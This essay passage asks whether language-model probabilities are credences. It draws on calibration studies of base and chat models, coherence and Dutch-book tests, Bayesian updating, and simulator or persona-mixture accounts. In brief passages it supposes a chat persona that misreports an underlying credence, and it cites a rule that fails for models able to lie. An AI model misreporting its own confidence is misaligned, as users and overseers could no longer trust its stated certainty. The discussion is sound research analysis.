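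None of this shows that an actual base model satisfies either side. For that, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining makes every adjustment that would lower the loss and be easy for the model to learn. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) proves a related result about multicalibration, which means calibration within many groups of cases at once. Roughly, if a small network can express a set of corrections, those corrections would barely improve the lowest-loss networks of a somewhat larger size. But ordinary training may not find those lowest-loss networks.

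The assumption that training leaves no gain available from better calibration has failed before. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that the leading language models of the time produced increasingly random text the longer they wrote. A calibration procedure fixed this and also improved the models' ordinary prediction loss. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) attributes the drift to errors that build up as a model continues its own text. These results are a reason not to extend the theory to long documents, though they don't directly conflict with calibration on short answers.

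There is another gap between proof and conjecture. An adjustment to whole replies has to work one token at a time, so the model must change its first token before the reply exists. Nakkiran and colleagues show what this takes. The probability of each candidate token, before rescaling, must be multiplied by

$$1 + (e^{\tau(c)} - 1)\, g$$

where $g$ is the chance that a reply containing that token will end up in the largest group. Suppose again that the factor $e^{\tau(c)}$ is 0.64. An opening "Paris" has $g = 1$, so the multiplier is 0.64. An opening "Rome" has $g = 0$ and a multiplier of 1. If "The" leaves the chance of a Paris answer at 70%, its multiplier is 0.75. After rescaling, "Paris" is less likely than before, "Rome" is more likely and "The" hasn't changed.

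A model that can estimate $g$ therefore provably needs only a small extra circuit to make the adjustment. It is still a conjecture that training would produce this circuit, since even a small circuit can be hard to learn.

The theory also covers only the probability a model gives its top answer. It could explain why 0.7 is right for Paris, but not how the other 0.3 divides between Rome and Berlin. Nakkiran and colleagues think that when there are many possible answers, there would be too many adjustments for a model to learn them all.

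### Base models on open questions

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on base and chat models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and two sets of factual questions. Of these, TriviaQA contains quiz questions, and SimpleQA contains questions its makers chose because they were difficult for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Each prompt included five solved examples that showed the model whether to answer with a word or phrase or with a full sentence. On the mathematics datasets, they also tested answers with step-by-step reasoning.

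Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in short answers or full sentences. On OpenMathInstruct-2, for example, the base versions of Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had errors between 0.017 and 0.031 on a smoothed version of ECE. The full-sentence results are more informative because the experimenters had deliberately varied the phrasing of their examples. The SimpleQA results are also informative because the questions are so hard that a calibrated model's answers must vary considerably across its 50 replies.

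Many of the chat models were miscalibrated, mostly by being overconfident. The theory allows this for any model whose last stage of training didn't use a proper loss.

Among base models that answered directly, accuracy and calibration error showed no correlation, and models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as large ones. In the multiple-choice results, however, calibration improved with size, and the smallest Pythia models were poorly calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge the difference but don't explain it. Perhaps small models have learned less about exam questions with lettered options than about plain questions followed by their answers. Some of the Pythia models are also far smaller than any that Nakkiran and colleagues tested.

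### Predicting an answer before giving it

If the theory is right, a model should be well calibrated when it can easily learn to predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in all three styles of reply.

For each question, they sampled 50 replies and kept only the final answers. They then trained a small LoRA add-on to produce those answers immediately, with the same frequencies. On 2,000 held-out questions, they measured how far its predictions were from the original model's answers. In the step-by-step case, the add-on had to give the number that the reasoning would have reached, without doing the reasoning. A wrong answer counted as a success if the original model would have given it.

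The model tended to be well calibrated where the add-on predicted its answers well, and poorly calibrated where it didn't. But there are only 15 points, from one dataset and one model family, and the poorly calibrated ones are mostly step-by-step answers, so something else about reasoning could cause both the poor prediction and the poor calibration. The one exception helps here, because the 0.5-billion-parameter model answering in sentences was hard to predict and badly calibrated although it did no reasoning.

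The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so in principle one could run it on questions that nobody has answered and forecast whether the model's confidence will match its accuracy.

On this account, the model has to estimate how likely it is to answer "Paris", which is different from how likely "Paris" is to be correct. A student who always ticks C can predict her own answers perfectly and know nothing about the subject. The training text connects the model's estimate to the truth, because if "Paris" is the right continuation less often than the model predicts, the loss pushes its probability down. The model can therefore learn to say "Paris" with the right frequency without separately judging whether it is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues put "knows" in quotation marks when they write that a model "knows" its own answer distribution. They mean that a small addition to the network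 can learn this distribution, which doesn't show that the network was already using such an estimate.

Step-by-step reasoning makes this kind of prediction difficult. In the conference version of their paper, Nakkiran and colleagues' intuition is that a model can't predict its final answer before it has finished generating, which is why writing out the steps helps on a hard problem. The base models that were calibrated on mathematics when they answered directly were underconfident when they reasoned first. On OpenMathInstruct-2, the calibration error of the three Qwen3 models rose to between 0.20 and 0.23.

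Underconfidence follows from how the replies are counted. Suppose 30 of 50 chains of reasoning reach the correct total and the other 20 go wrong in various ways, so the confidence is 0.6. Across many GSM8K problems like this one, the most common answer is almost always right, because correct chains agree with one another while the mistakes vary. Anyone who took 0.6 as the model's credence would greatly underestimate how likely its answer is to be right. The theory predicts only that calibration may fail here, not in which direction. With reasoning, the chat models were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

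### Why calibration may not carry over to a new test

Strictly, the theory covers only questions drawn from the same distribution as the training text. A model can be calibrated on a mixture of questions but miscalibrated on every part of it. Suppose a model is 70% confident on 100 chemistry questions and gets 80 right, and is equally confident on 100 law questions and gets 60 right. Its accuracy over all 200 is 70%, which matches its confidence, but on a test of only law questions it is overconfident by ten percentage points.

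To remove that error, training would have to lower the model's confidence on law and raise it on chemistry, which requires the model to tell the two apart. Nakkiran and colleagues think their four datasets are easy to recognise, and that pretraining text is varied enough for a base model to behave as if it had trained on each of them. This may not be true of an unusual test, which could be why Anthropic's 52B model, calibrated on ordinary MMLU questions, did much worse when "none of the above" replaced the last option.

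Nobody has an independent measure of how close a test must be to the training text for the theory to apply. Nakkiran and colleagues say that TruthfulQA, with its common misconceptions, falls outside their conditions, so miscalibration there would be consistent with the theory. The theory is also consistent with the earlier finding by Kadavath and colleagues that their largest base model was well calibrated on TruthfulQA. Base models can also reproduce errors in their training text, as Kalai and colleagues note, so a model could match that text perfectly and still be miscalibrated about the facts.

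## Does good calibration show that a probability is a credence?

Good calibration does not show that a probability is a credence, because a predictor can be calibrated without having credences. Even if a base model's answer probabilities match its accuracy on every test anyone sets, it may put 60% on Jupiter without believing to degree 0.6 that Jupiter has the shortest day. Calibration is also not necessary for having credences, since a person's credences can be poorly calibrated.

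A program that gives every option 25% on a balanced four-option test is perfectly calibrated but has no information about the subject matter of the questions. A slightly better program could read only the subject heading, look up how often a certain student has been right in that subject, and report that figure as its confidence in each of her answers. The figures might range from 0.5 in law to 0.9 in marketing and match her accuracy at every level, although the program has no credence about any individual question.

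Suppose a quiz player is 90% sure of each of her answers but gets only 70% of them right. She is badly calibrated, but she still has credences, since she would pay up to $90 for a ticket that pays $100 if her next answer is right. Calling her overconfident also presupposes that she is confident. So the poor calibration of chat models doesn't show that post-training removed their credences, just as the good calibration of base models doesn't show that they had any.

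### What researchers mean by a model's confidence

Keeling and Street's semantic claim is that when researchers attribute confidence to a model, they literally mean a credence. Keeling and Street reject two looser interpretations. The first is that "the model is 75% confident" is shorthand for the probability of a token. They reject it because researchers attribute confidence about facts such as who directed a film, not only about the next token. The second is that the phrase refers to a useful number that engineers have tuned to match accuracy. They reject it because many of these researchers want to build honest models, which report their own internal state faithfully. Some researchers also warn that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person, and that warning only makes sense if calibration and confidence are different things.

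Keeling and Street's metaphysical claim is that language models plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. A model that navigates a simulated environment by text commands and then describes the layout might do this because it has degrees of confidence about where things are, or by using statistical patterns in language. Classifiers trained on a model's internal activity can separate true statements from false ones better than chance, but this shows only that the network carries information about truth. Keeling and Street note that the classifiers would work equally well on a system of desires that happened to correlate with the truth.

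The epistemic claim most seriously weakens the inference from calibration to credence. It holds that even if models have credences, the usual ways of measuring them may not track them, in which case most published attributions would be false. A stated confidence is a random draw from the model's output distribution, so a model may write 75% on one run and 90% on the next. Asking the same question a hundred times and counting the answers reduces the effect of chance, but the counts depend on settings that the user chooses, such as temperature, a number that divides the raw scores before the softmax. Halving the temperature turns a 60–40 split into about 69–31 without changing the network. Keeling and Street allow that the temperature used in training, usually 1, is a principled choice, but they find no account of why the frequencies should reflect a credence even at that temperature.

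### From tokens to propositions

Reading the token probabilities directly avoids the random draws. It requires a rule for turning probabilities of tokens into probabilities of propositions, and Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose one that they call the Minimal Assent Connection. Ask the model "Is it the case that $p$?" and add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent, such as "yes", "yeah" and "I couldn't agree more". Call the total $as(p)$, and let $ds(p)$ be the total for replies that dissent. The model's credence in $p$ is then

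$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Suppose $p$ is that Jupiter has the shortest day of the four planets. The model assigns a probability of 0.42 to "yes", 0.06 to other ways of agreeing, 0.12 to ways of disagreeing, 0.20 to "probably", and 0.20 to evasions such as "As an AI language model I cannot address this". The probability of "yes" alone is too low to be the credence, because the model can agree in other words. The total for agreeing, 0.48, is still too low, because some of the remaining probability goes to evasions, which have nothing to do with Jupiter. Dividing 0.48 by 0.60, the total for agreeing and disagreeing, gives a credence of 0.80.

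Keeling and Street reject a nearly identical rule because of replies like "probably". These are neither plain assent nor evasion, but they express an attitude to the proposition, so a principled rule should count them, and it isn't clear how. Counting "probably" as assent would raise the figure to 0.85. Hofweber and colleagues leave such replies out on purpose, so that they can ask whether a model's "I'm certain" matches its credence. They couldn't ask this if the phrase had helped to determine the credence. That is a fair reason, but leaving the replies out has an odd result. A model that gave "probably" 98%, "yes" 1.9% and "no" 0.1% would have a credence of 0.95, although its usual reply suggests something lower.

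As Keeling and Street point out, a model can also give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", and it would be arbitrary to base a rule for measuring its credence on just one of these questions.

Hofweber and colleagues also say that their rule captures only revealed belief and won't work for a model that can lie. This matters for the distortion reading because, if the chat persona misreports an underlying credence of 0.6, its "yes" and "no" tokens are part of the misreport, and the rule will return something like the persona's 0.95.

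The formula gives a number for any language model, including a base model, but Hofweber and colleagues don't think base models generally have beliefs. A false belief is defective just because it is false, whereas nothing is wrong with imagining something false. The function of a base model's internal states is to help predict the training text, so a false picture of the world would not be defective if it predicted the text better. Fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers can make truth part of that function, and the same states can then become beliefs.

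On this view the well-calibrated 60% is not a credence, but the poorly calibrated 95% might be. It is debatable how far preference fine-tuning rewards truth in practice. Raters also reward answers for being helpful or concise, and, as Hofweber and colleagues concede, they can only reward what they believe to be true. The view also makes belief depend on the purpose of the training. Hofweber and colleagues argue that training on text selected for its truth could give a model beliefs, while training on text that merely happened to be true might not. Two identical networks could then differ in whether they have beliefs, and no calibration test could detect the difference.

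### Do the probabilities fit together?

If a number is a credence, it should be consistent with the agent's other credences. Someone who would pay $70 for a ticket that pays $100 if $p$ is true, and $60 for one that pays $100 if $p$ is false, spends $130 and gets back $100 either way. Philosophers call this a Dutch book. Hofweber and colleagues use a related argument from the philosopher James Joyce, based on accuracy instead of money. Moving the credences in $p$ and not-$p$ from 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the sum of squared errors from 0.45 to 0.405 if $p$ is true, and from 0.65 to 0.605 if it is false. Joyce proved that any set of credences that breaks the probability axioms can be made more accurate in this way, whatever the facts are.

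Calibration doesn't guarantee that the probabilities a model gives for a statement being true and for it being false add up to one. Suppose half of 100 statements are true. Asked whether each is true, a model always answers 0.5. Asked whether each is false, it answers 0.8 for fifty statements, of which forty are false, and 0.2 for the other fifty, of which ten are false. The model is perfectly calibrated on both questions, but its two answers for each statement add up to either 1.3 or 0.7.

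In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) found misses of about that size in Qwen3.8-27B, a chat model. They used 160 items with three possible labels each, such as whether a hypothesis follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. For every label, they asked the model whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not. When they used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token, rescaled to add up to one, the pairs missed by 0.293 on average. In 196 of 480 pairs, the model rejected both the statement and its negation. When the model wrote out its probabilities instead, the average miss fell to 0.122.

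The first-token test is close to a simplified version of the Minimal Assent Connection that Hofweber and colleagues recommend for practical use. They don't require $cr(p)$ and $cr(\text{not-}p)$ to add up to one, so they could say that Qwen has credences and is irrational. It seems at least as likely that the model leans towards the word "no" largely regardless of the question. Li and colleagues found that Qwen also gave too little probability to the other two labels when they were named without "not", so confusion over negation can't be the whole explanation.

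Written forecasts can be incoherent too. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave 15 chat models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked, in separate sessions, for the probability of 14 overlapping outcomes the next day. One set of answers put 40% on a small fall, 38.33% on a small rise, and 81.67% on one or the other, which should have been 78.33%. Andrews and Sarkar calculated the profit per dollar staked that a bettor could guarantee from each model's answers. It ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, but Brier scores, which compare forecasts with outcomes, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216 despite the hundredfold difference in coherence.

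Random variation wasn't the main cause of the incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B, which gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time. Irrelevant remarks, such as a note that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning, made its answers less coherent. Asking for all 14 probabilities at once removed nearly all the incoherence. The model can evidently produce a consistent set of forecasts when it is asked every question together, but that doesn't mean it draws on such a set when it is asked them one at a time.

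Incoherence alone can't show that a model has no credences, because people have credences and their probability judgements are incoherent too. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which GPT-4's probability judgements broke the rules of probability in much the same ways as human judgements. It also matters whose judgements a test compares. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends giving the model a single role, such as weather forecaster, and testing coherence within it, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. If credences belong to personas, disagreement between two personas isn't incoherence, just as disagreement between two people isn't.

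For a model trained only on text, incoherent probabilities may even be a sign of good training, because a model that accurately predicts people who contradict one another should reflect their contradictions. Hofweber and colleagues report related work in which they pretrained a model from scratch on partly synthetic text whose consistency they controlled. The model's probabilities appeared to track how incoherent the text was.

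### Evidence and choices

A credence should also change by the right amount when new evidence comes in. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested this in base models with up to about 14 billion parameters. In one example, the text says "My favourite author is" and the model gives probabilities to Jane Austen and William Shakespeare. The researchers then insert a line in which the speaker prefers reading social observers. Bayes' theorem fixes how far the odds between two names $c_1$ and $c_2$ should move on evidence $x$:

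$$\log\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)} = \log\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}$$

The left side is the observed update. The right side is the expected update, calculated from the probability the model assigns to the inserted line after each author's name. Across the models reported in detail, the correlation between the two sides ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 and rose with model size. But the updates were too small. Their slopes ranged from 0.30 to 0.48, while a perfect updater would have a slope of 1. Llama 3.1 (8B) had a slope of 0.46, so evidence that should multiply the odds by 8 multiplies them by about 2.6.

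So base models do respond to evidence in roughly the right direction. But in this example, both the proposition, which is about the speaker's taste, and the evidence concern the speaker. A model could do well by working out who is writing, without having a view of its own on anything the writer discusses. Imran and colleagues caution that token probabilities may be a poor proxy for beliefs that guide action.

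A correct probability doesn't show how much new evidence would change it. Someone who has seen a coin land heads 32 times in 64 flips and someone who has never seen it flipped may both say 50%, but ten heads in a row should move the second person much more. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) applies this idea to language models. An ideal observer would treat a list of 64 observations and a summary of the same counts as equal evidence. In the models tested, the strength of a belief depended more on the form of the evidence and the question used to measure the belief than on the amount of evidence.

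Credences also guide choices, and chat models do better here. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine chat models for 16 judgements and decisions about each of 500 cases in three areas. The cases included patients who might need a kidney test and games in which one player is secretly a werewolf. For each case, they used some of the model's answers to infer a single hidden number, its supposed degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single stated probability captured over 90% of this predictive power in the best models.

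*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) reports less encouraging results from six chat models with at most 12 billion parameters. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the action their stated belief implied. Telling a model what was at stake also shifted its stated belief, though the stakes shouldn't affect a credence about the facts. Model size may explain part of the conflict between the two papers' results, since Smolin and Wilder found weaker models less predictable too. Smolin and Wilder's test is also easier to pass. It fits a separate threshold for most kinds of decision, so a model that bets only when it is unreasonably sure still counts as predictable.

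Smolin and Wilder also let two models reason about the same case several times before stating a probability. About half the variation in the stated probabilities depended on which line of reasoning preceded them. If these probabilities are credences, some of them seem to belong to a particular conversation rather than to the trained network.

### What calibration can still tell us

A defender of calibration can reply that the 25% program is too simple a counterexample. If a model is right on 95% of the answers to which it assigns 0.95 and on 30% of those to which it assigns 0.3, it must be using some information that distinguishes the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong. Large base models do this across many subjects, and presumably something in the network explains it.

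This is a good reply, and it uses calibration as evidence in an inference to the best explanation of the kind Keeling and Street discuss. A credence about each answer would explain good calibration, but so would a network that estimates how likely it is to give each answer, if training keeps those estimates in line with the text. Observing good calibration therefore gives little reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

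The same reasoning applies to the loss of calibration. For two rival readings $R_1$ and $R_2$ and a piece of evidence $E$, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(R_1 \mid E)}{P(R_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid R_1)}{P(E \mid R_2)} \times \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}$$

If chat models were 80% likely to become overconfident under one reading and 40% likely under the other, finding that they are overconfident would double the odds in favour of the first reading. If the likelihood were 80% under both, the finding would not change the odds, however naturally either reading explained it.

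A reading's 80% also has to be justified without using the result. A persona that misreports a credence could just as well be underconfident as overconfident. The distortion reading therefore predicts overconfidence only if we also assume that post-training favours an assistant that sounds sure, and that assumption needs its own evidence. The change in calibration favours one reading over another only to the extent that the first made the change more probable.

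## Can a mixture of simulated authors explain both the calibration and its loss?

A mixture of simulated authors only partly explains a base model's calibration, and it doesn't by itself explain a chat model's overconfidence. If post-training only picked one well-informed author out of the mixture, the model would become more accurate and its calibration would stay the same or improve. The mixture can explain overconfidence only if we also assume that training picks an author who makes predictable mistakes, or that it changes what the chosen author says.

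### The simulator and its characters

In September 2022, the writer Janus argued that models like GPT continue texts by simulating whoever might have written them, and are neither agents pursuing goals nor oracles trying to answer questions. Alexander recounts this argument in *Janus' Simulators*, along with the story of a user who asked a model a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. The network was the same both times, but the second prompt implied a cleverer author. In Alexander's account, post-training punishes the model for simulating bad characters until it "only ever simulates one character", the helpful assistant.

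Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a language model to someone playing twenty questions who never picks an object. The model gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and if the user gives up and asks what the object was, it names one that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object. Shanahan and colleagues think that a model likewise never settles on one character to play, and that at any moment many characters are compatible with the conversation. In their view, a character can appear to have beliefs, but the simulator underneath has none, and a base model has no "true authentic voice".

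Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, illustrated the idea by training a small network on 10,000 documents from an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of claims, a third believed another set, and a third believed both sets, including the contradictions between them. Each document listed ten beliefs of one unnamed author. Halfway through a document, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for the first type, 89% of the documents the network generated fitted that type.

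In general, if $a$ ranges over the possible authors of a text $x$, the probability of a continuation $y$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_a p(a \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, a)$$

The first factor is the probability that author $a$ is writing, and the second is the probability that this author continues with $y$. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) describe human dialogue with the same formula, using an integral over the speaker's hidden emotions, beliefs and goals. They argue that a base model trained on enough representative text comes close to this distribution.

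Suppose the encyclopedia's two sets of claims are equally large and don't overlap, and a document opens with a claim from the first set. An author who believes only that set was twice as likely to write it as one who believes everything, so the probabilities of these two types of author are now 2/3 and 1/3. The next claim comes from the first set with probability 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. Such documents do continue that way 5/6 of the time, although no author in the encyclopedia is five-sixths sure of anything. Andreas infers that when a corpus's authors hold incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to believe any of their claims, and that only the authors it models in context have beliefs.

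### Two ways to reach 60%

An answer probability of 60% for Jupiter can come from either factor of the formula. Suppose half of the likely authors are writing an answer key and the other half are forum posters, 80% of whom repeat a popular error and write Saturn. Jupiter then gets

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$$

The network can predict perfectly well what a key would say. It just can't tell whether the text is a key.

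Now suppose the text is certainly an answer key, but the network has learned too little about planets to predict its contents and gives Jupiter 60%. The 60% comes from the limits of what the network has learned, not from an average of people's opinions, since whoever wrote the key was presumably sure of the answer. That makes it look much more like the model's own uncertainty, though it may still not be a credence. Hofweber and colleagues point out that tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, even though the snow knows nothing about it.

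An experimenter could tell these situations apart by having the model answer a second question of the same kind in the same document. If the doubt is about the author, a first answer of Jupiter raises the probability of a key from 0.5 to 0.83, so the correct answer to the next question gets a probability of 0.87. A first answer of Saturn rules out a key, so the correct answer to the next question gets only 0.2. If the text is certainly a key, the first answer should have little effect on the second.

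Even when a model's probabilities match the text exactly, it can be underconfident or overconfident about the facts, depending on what share of the authors are keys. When half are keys, the model's leading answer is correct on every such question, but its confidence is only 60%, so it is badly underconfident. When only 20% are keys, the correct answer gets 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 and the popular error gets 0.64, so the model is 64% confident and always wrong. A test that combined the two kinds of question could make the model look calibrated about the facts, but only if about 62% of the questions were of the first kind.

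Disagreement among authors therefore doesn't explain well why large base models are so well calibrated on exam questions. The model's uncertainty about what the answer key contains explains it much better. If the model gives 60% to answers that turn out to be in the key 60% of the time, and the key is correct, then 60% of those answers are correct. This may be the usual situation on a test like MMLU, since most answers that follow exam questions in the training text are presumably correct. The mixture formula still holds in this case, but differences among authors explain almost none of the calibration.

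Kadavath and colleagues found some evidence that networks contain information about what they don't know. They took two base models with 12 billion parameters and different training data, and trained each to predict from a quiz question alone whether it would answer correctly. On questions that only the first model got right, the average predicted chance of success was 0.463 for the first model and 0.409 for the second. On questions that only the second got right, the averages were 0.408 and 0.477. If these predictions reflected only how much people disagree about a question, each model's average shouldn't have been higher on the questions that only it got right. But the differences are only about six percentage points, and the different training data could also explain them by giving the two models different mixtures of simulated authors.

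### How an imitator of badly calibrated people can be calibrated

The blogger dynomight (2023), in *Are language models good at making predictions?*, asked GPT-4 for probabilities on 5,000 questions from the prediction-market site Manifold. Although the prompt described the model as an expert superforecaster, its forecasts were overconfident. Events it gave a 20% chance happened 35% to 40% of the time, and events it gave an 80% chance happened 60% to 75% of the time.

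That was the chat model. In the comments, one reader said that base models do much better. Another, Sune, replied that this would be very surprising, because a model that writes down a percentage is imitating the percentages in its training text, which are unlikely to be well calibrated. Sune would expect calibrated frequencies if a model wrote many continuations of a story and someone counted how many ended in a given event. A third reader, justinpombrio, added that if people rounded their forecasts to the nearest 10%, a model imitating them would do the same.

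The base models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested were poorly calibrated when they stated percentages in writing, so for written percentages there was no good calibration to explain or lose. Poor calibration is roughly what one should expect from models that imitate people.

A network can assign accurate probabilities to a person's answers without sharing her confidence in them. The quiz player described earlier is 90% sure of every answer but right only 70% of the time. Her answer sheets record the letters she chose, not how sure she was. If a network trained on them gives certain letters a probability of 70% and she writes those letters 70% of the time, it is calibrated about her answers, however confident she is in them. Her confidence would matter only if the sheets recorded it and the network had to predict it too. A good imitator would then write "90%" and be as overconfident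 as she is.

So an imitator needn't copy anyone's overconfidence, but it does copy mistakes, and these can spoil its calibration about the facts. Suppose the network gives one letter a 70% probability on each of a hundred questions, and the player writes that letter on 70 of them. She is right 70% of the time whether or not she writes the predicted letter, and when she is wrong, each of the other three options is equally likely to be correct. The predicted letter is then correct on 49 of the 70 questions where she writes it, and on about three of the 30 where she doesn't. The network is 70% confident and 52% correct, despite being perfectly calibrated about her answers. Had it learned from correct answer keys, it would have been right on 70.

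A model that imitates badly calibrated people can be well calibrated about the facts if the text it imitates is mostly correct. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't distinguish "the truth" from "what humans say". The two coincide on most exam questions, so we can't tell from good results there which one the model is tracking.

### What selecting an author should do

Suppose post-training changes only the first factor of the formula, raising the probability of an answer key to one without changing what each author would write.

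| Likely authors | Leading answer before | Leading answer after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% keys, 50% posters | Jupiter, 60% | Jupiter, 100% |
| 20% keys, 80% posters | Saturn, 64% | Jupiter, 100% |
| All keys, contents uncertain | Jupiter, 60% | Jupiter, 60% |

The model becomes more confident where it was unclear which author was writing, and it is right every time. Its confidence doesn't change where the author was already certain, because selecting a key gives the network no information about what the key contains.

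On a hypothetical test with a hundred questions from the top row and a hundred from the bottom row, the model before selection is 60% confident throughout and gets 160 of the 200 right, so its ECE is 0.20. After selection, it is certain and always right on the first hundred, and 60% confident and 60% right on the other hundred, so its ECE is zero. Selecting a reliable author has made the model more confident and better calibrated.

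Supposing that the selected author is a very self-assured expert doesn't help explain the loss of calibration. Shanahan and colleagues describe a model that was trained before Argentina won the World Cup in 2022 and claims that France are the champions. They interpret it as playing a knowledgeable person from 2018. This explains the confident tone of the false statement. But if the network couldn't predict which country such a person would name, it would still divide its probability between several countries, and the reply would sound equally sure whichever one it sampled.

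Post-training does seem to select among simulated authors to some extent. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, found that fine-tuning a model on one set of facts made it more truthful on topics the training hadn't covered. Facts about one topic don't teach a model the facts of another, but they could shift it towards simulating a truthful kind of author. Joshi and colleagues could also predict whether an answer would be truthful from the model's internal state before it answered. These findings concern truthfulness, though, and if selecting different authors made a model more truthful, an increase in its confidence would be justified too.

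The chat models in the six open pairs became much more confident than selection among simulated authors would explain. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that, without the chat template, accuracy rose by an average of only 3.7 percentage points, while ECE rose by 13.1 points. If a calibrated base model gained 3.7 points of accuracy through selection alone, its average confidence should have risen by about the same amount, and its ECE should have stayed about the same. The plain-document prompt also announced a multiple-choice question with its answer, which leaves little doubt about the kind of text, so selection would have had little effect.

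### Could a different author explain the overconfidence?

A defender of the mixture reading can reply that post-training selects the wrong sort of author. If it kept only the forum posters, the model would give Saturn 80% and be confident but wrong. This could happen, since raters who share a popular error will prefer replies that repeat it. But the model should then lose accuracy on the questions where it becomes overconfident. In all six pairs, the chat model was more accurate overall than its base model.

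For selection alone to produce Qwen3 (4B)'s apparent 97% confidence at 73% accuracy, the network would also have to simulate an author who gets about a quarter of the MMLU questions wrong, and predict nearly all of that author's wrong answers. It is hard to think of anyone in the training text whose mistakes a network could have learned so thoroughly.

If the base model gave every option some probability, we can describe any change on a single question as selection among its simulated authors. Suppose the probability of "Jupiter" rises from 60% to 95%. Perhaps 63% of the base model's authors write "Jupiter" 95% of the time, the other 37% never do, and post-training selects the first group. Since we can find such a split for any change of this kind, it explains nothing without independent evidence for the two groups, such as the same groups accounting for the model's answers to other questions.

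Post-training may instead change what an author says, the second factor. It could keep the answer-key author but raise the probability of Jupiter from 60% to 95%, perhaps because rewards keep reinforcing the answer that is already most probable. The resulting overconfidence would come from whatever raised the probability, not from the mixture. Even Kang and colleagues, who defend the mixture account of base models, say that chat models no longer have a simple description as mixtures of human speakers.

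Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their chat versions on conversations from five collections, including Reddit threads and chats with AI assistants. They measured the probability each model gave to what people said next and to continuations it had generated itself. A model that captures how people talk should give the two about the same probability, and the base models nearly did. The chat models gave their own continuations very high probability and the human ones much lower, even though they were prompted to continue as the user.

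This is a kind of overconfidence about what people will say, and it doesn't show whether the chat models were too sure of any fact. It also fits both explanations of the change, since a model stuck in the assistant's voice would predict users badly, and so would one that had become too sure of what any speaker would say.

Alternatively, post-training may create a new author, the assistant. No author in the training text answers every question with the option the network rates most likely, but the assistant could. If the network favoured Jupiter by 60 to 40, the assistant would always choose Jupiter, and the network could learn to predict that choice with near certainty. The 95% would then accurately predict the assistant's answer but overstate the chance that the answer is correct. This gives the mixture reading a plausible account of overconfidence, but it makes the assistant's choice depend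 on a 60–40 weighing somewhere in the network. If that weighing survives in the chat model, the mixture reading includes most of what the distortion reading claims.

### Questions with popular wrong answers

Uncertainty about the author should matter most on questions that many people get wrong in the same way, like those in TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA results that Andreas reports date from the time of GPT-3, but they fit the mixture reading well. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, about 38% of the answers were true, and large models did worse than small ones, as one would expect if they were better at predicting popular errors. The share of true answers rose to 58% when the prompt attributed them to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

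None of these prompts gave any information about the test questions, so the differences must come from something like a change of author. But the network still got 42% of the questions wrong when prompted with the description of Professor Smith. Either the description didn't make the network simulate a truthful author, or the network couldn't predict what a truthful author would say.

When Kadavath and colleagues showed their base models the answer options for TruthfulQA questions, the larger models no longer did worse than the smaller ones, and the largest was well calibrated. A list of lettered options may suggest an exam with an answer key. Any solved examples in the prompt also came from TruthfulQA, and these would suggest an author who avoids popular errors. The good calibration could therefore come from a format that had already established what kind of author was writing, but they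 didn't test this explanation.

A direct test would compare a base model with its chat version on two sets of questions, one where a wrong answer is popular and one about obscure facts with no common misconception. If post-training selects a truthful author, the chat model should become more accurate and more confident on the first set and stay about the same on the second. If it selects an author prone to popular errors, the chat model should be overconfident mainly on the first set. Overconfidence on the obscure facts would mean that training had changed the answers themselves, because the base model's uncertainty on those questions was not about which author to simulate.

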